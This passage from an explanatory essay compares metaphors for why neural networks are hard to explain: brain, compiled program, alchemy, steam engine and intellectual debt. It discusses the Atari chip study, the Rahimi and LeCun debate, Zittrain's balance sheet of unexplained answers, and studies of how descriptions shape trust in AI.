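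*Interpretability through two lenses* argues that "grown" is a better description than "black box", but that researchers should also look for simple general principles, as physicists do. Such a principle could explain why networks tend to develop certain kinds of features, but explaining why a model refused a particular request requires an account of that model's network.

### Brain science tested on a games console

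The brain is the oldest comparison, since artificial neurons are named after real ones. It suggests that networks are hard to explain because so many parts interact and no designer gave each part its function. Researchers can also borrow methods from neuroscience, such as recording from neurons and disabling them. Fast Company reports that Anthropic's researchers looked to neuroscience for ideas.

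It is hard to check whether these methods explain brains correctly, because nobody knows the correct explanations. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried them on the processor of a 1970s Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the processor's 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

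In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still produce the first image of each of three games. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one, so a neuroscientist might conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

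A transistor isn't necessarily specific to a game just because disabling it stops only that game, since transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers. If one circuit handles carrying in addition, and Donkey Kong is the only game that has to carry a 1 before its first image appears, disabling that circuit would stop only Donkey Kong.

The other methods also produced plausible results:

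| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors follow it closely | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Average the activity in each area | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | They are by-products of the computation |
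| Infer which areas influence which others | No influence of the accumulator on the registers in Pitfall (both store numbers) | The accumulator does affect them |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real, but reveal little about how the chip computes |

An electronics student would explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, but none of the methods led to that description.

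Jonas and Kording's chip simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and they could alter any transistor. Researchers have the same advantage with artificial networks. They can record every activation, change any part and repeat the run from the same starting point, whereas a living brain is noisy and can reorganise itself after damage. The chip study suggests that this advantage isn't enough by itself to explain a system. Even with complete access, nobody can try every combination of changes. Pairs alone number about 6 million for the chip's transistors and about 47 billion for the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

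The study is a better argument against particular methods than against understanding networks in general. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, or had known to look for circuits that add. Ameisen and colleagues had that control when they studied addition, because they chose every sum that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on. Replacing Texas features with California ones was also a stricter test than disabling a transistor, because it tested a prediction of a specific new answer, while disabling a transistor shows only that something depended on it.

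The chip was in one respect easier to explain than a network, because engineers had designed it as a hierarchy of modules, so there was a clear description to find. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy, and the same is true of large trained networks.

### A program without its source code

When programmers write source code, they name the quantities the program uses. A program called a compiler then translates the code into instructions for the processor and usually drops the names. A loan officer's rule "refuse if debts > limit × income" becomes instructions to multiply the numbers at two memory addresses and compare the result with the number at a third. Reverse engineers try to work out what a program does from the compiled version alone.

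In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its design to the processor that runs the program, and its activations to the contents of memory. Like a compiled program, the network comes without variable names. The bank's network multiplies a value by −0.5 on the way to B, but a reader learns little from this without knowing that the value is income and that B stands for a heavy debt load. Olah therefore thinks researchers should first divide the activations into parts with clear meanings, so that they can then read each parameter as a connection between two of those parts.

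The comparison with compiled programs gives some reason for optimism. People can understand programs with huge numbers of possible inputs because they read the code instead of testing every input. For example, 40 yes-or-no inputs give about a trillion possible cases, too many to check one by one, but a line of code such as "refuse if more than 20 answers are yes" covers them all. Olah doesn't expect a short explanation, and he expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. But he notes that people have often managed to understand even compiled operating systems.

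The main weakness of the comparison with compiled programs is that a network never had any source code. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says that training goes straight from the objective to the parameters. Reverse engineers know that a readable version of the program once existed, but nobody can be sure that a network has one. Programs also tend to store one thing in each place in memory, while a polysemantic neuron seems to store several. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, this difference is smaller than Olah thought in 2022.

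Researchers can use both this comparison and the organism one. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah likened a network to an alien organism and to an unknown program found on the internet.

### Alchemy and the steam engine

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy". According to Synced (2017), he added that alchemy had worked and had helped people invent many things. Recht, who shared the award, explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that he and Rahimi didn't mean the word as an insult. They meant a way of working that produces practical results, and they worried that those results were outpacing researchers' understanding.

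Comparing machine learning to alchemy suggests that models are hard to explain because researchers don't know why their own training techniques work, and that the remedy is more rigour. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asks for simple experiments and simple theorems that would also help newcomers, and says that "math for math's sake won't help".

He was replying to Yann LeCun of Facebook, one of the best-known researchers on neural networks. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun calls the comparison insulting and wrong. He argues that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He also considers Rahimi's attitude dangerous because, by his account, researchers had earlier abandoned neural networks for more than ten years when they could prove little about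 them, even though the networks worked. He compares that decision to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

LeCun's argument is a good reason to keep using methods that lack a theory, but it doesn't show that a theory will arrive soon. His examples are all inventions that scientists eventually explained. Nuclear technology is a counterexample to his rule, since Fast Company notes that scientists had a firm grasp of nuclear physics before anyone built a bomb or a power plant. Rahimi and LeCun agree that more understanding would be good. The history of cryptography suggests that a field can gain that understanding, since Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) also likens early cryptography to alchemy.

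In October 2026, Ball used the steam engine again to argue that the present ignorance about AI is "not an unprecedented state of affairs", but Amodei calls it "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Both may be right, because the two kinds of ignorance differ. The builders of early steam engines had no theory of heat, but they knew what the boiler, valves and piston were for, so they could often explain why a particular engine had stopped. The makers of a language model usually can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

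Thermodynamics also answered a different kind of question. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot found that the most efficient engine possible depends only on two temperatures. In modern form, with temperatures in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), his result is

highest efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

An engine that takes in heat at 150 °C and releases it at 20 °C can turn at most 1 − 293/423, or about 31%, of the heat into work. This limit is the same for every design, so it can't explain why a particular engine broke down. A similar theory of training, or the theory Rahimi wanted, might predict how accurate a network will be, but it wouldn't explain why the bank rejected the applicant.

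### Borrowing against an explanation

In his 2019 essay *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain says that people who use an answer without knowing why it works take on a debt, which they can repay by finding the explanation. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, for example, and an explanation of how it works followed in 1995. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that nobody knows how it works.

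Here the obstacle is partly that an owner may see little reason to pay for an explanation once a model gives useful answers. Zittrain adds that the academics who would most like to explain the models often don't have them or the data, because companies hold both.

Zittrain also describes what can go wrong while systems remain unexplained. They may fail in unusual situations, as when Google's classifier identified a photograph of a cat as guacamole after changes too small for people to see. Systems can also affect one another. In 2011, two sellers offered the same second-hand book on Amazon. One always charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other always charged 127.059% of the first one's. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million.

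The book is an odd example of intellectual debt, because both pricing rules were easy to understand. Nobody had looked at what they would do together. Labelling each neuron in a network might likewise leave unexplained what the neurons do together.

Zittrain proposes a balance sheet of these debts, in which institutions would record where they rely on unexplained answers. Researchers would also get access to important models and data that companies now keep secret. Society could then try to explain the riskiest answers first. He sees no need to explain a model that invents pizza recipes, but wants explanations for models that make medical recommendations.

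People who take on this kind of debt, unlike bank customers, don't know how much they owe or whether they can repay it. Zittrain himself mentions that some phenomena may be predictable but have no simple theory. Even when a general explanation is found, it may not explain individual cases. The 1995 explanation of aspirin describes how the drug works, but not why it failed to cure a particular person's headache.

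### Do metaphors change how people judge AI?

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether a description changes how people rate the same service. Participants planned a trip with the help of a chatbot. Beforehand, most of them read that the bot was modelled on a certain kind of person, such as a toddler or a "shrewd travel executive", while a control group read no description. The bot was really a hidden human, who didn't know which description the participant had seen. After the researchers had excluded 13 people who suspected this, 140 remained. The ratings run from 1 to 5:

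| Average rating | Bot described as less competent | Bot described as highly competent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Participants who expected little were pleasantly surprised, and those who expected an expert were less forgiving. A second experiment, with 120 people, compared five levels of competence, and only the lowest, the toddler, brought a large benefit. In a third study, people were more interested in trying a bot when its description suggested competence and warmth, so descriptions that attract users may also lead to disappointment.

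These results have limited relevance to the comparisons above. Khadpe and colleagues tested descriptions of a bot's character, whereas "grown" and "black box" are about why people can't explain a bot. The hidden human also did the job well, and a modest description might not help a bot that does it badly. The ratings measured satisfaction, so they don't show whether any description helped people predict what the bot would do.

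*From tools to thieves* (2025) instead asked people for their own metaphors for AI. Demographic factors and how people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. The metaphors explained a further 3% and 2%. This was a survey rather than an experiment, so the metaphors may not have caused these differences; people might call AI a thief because they already distrust it.

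### Which comparison to use

The best comparison depends on what someone wants to know. The blurry JPEG, for instance, helps explain why a chatbot gets details wrong. None of the comparisons can explain why a bank refused a particular customer, because that requires facts about that decision.

| Comparison | Obstacle to an explanation | Where it misleads | What it suggests doing | Question it suits |
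|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | No access | Owners can see every number | Test from outside or demand access | Why can't I check the decision myself? |
| Glass box | Numbers without known meanings | Outsiders still can't see in | Interpret the parts | Why can't the makers just look inside? |
| Organism | Nobody designed the parts | Developers can copy, rewind and retrain a network | Experiment and study its growth | How can people make something they don't understand? |
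| Brain | Too many interacting parts | Researchers can record and alter everything in a network | Record and disable parts | How do researchers find out what a part does? |
| Compiled program | Missing names | There never was any source code | Identify the variables, then read the parameters | What would a full explanation look like? |
| Alchemy | No theory of why techniques work | Concerns training, not single answers | Run simple, rigorous experiments | Do engineers know why their methods work? |
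| Steam engine | Theory comes later | Its builders knew what each part was for | Keep building while looking for a theory | Has this happened before? |
| Debt | Little motive to explain what works | Nobody knows the amount owed | Record the debts and repay the riskiest first | Should we rely on answers nobody can explain? |
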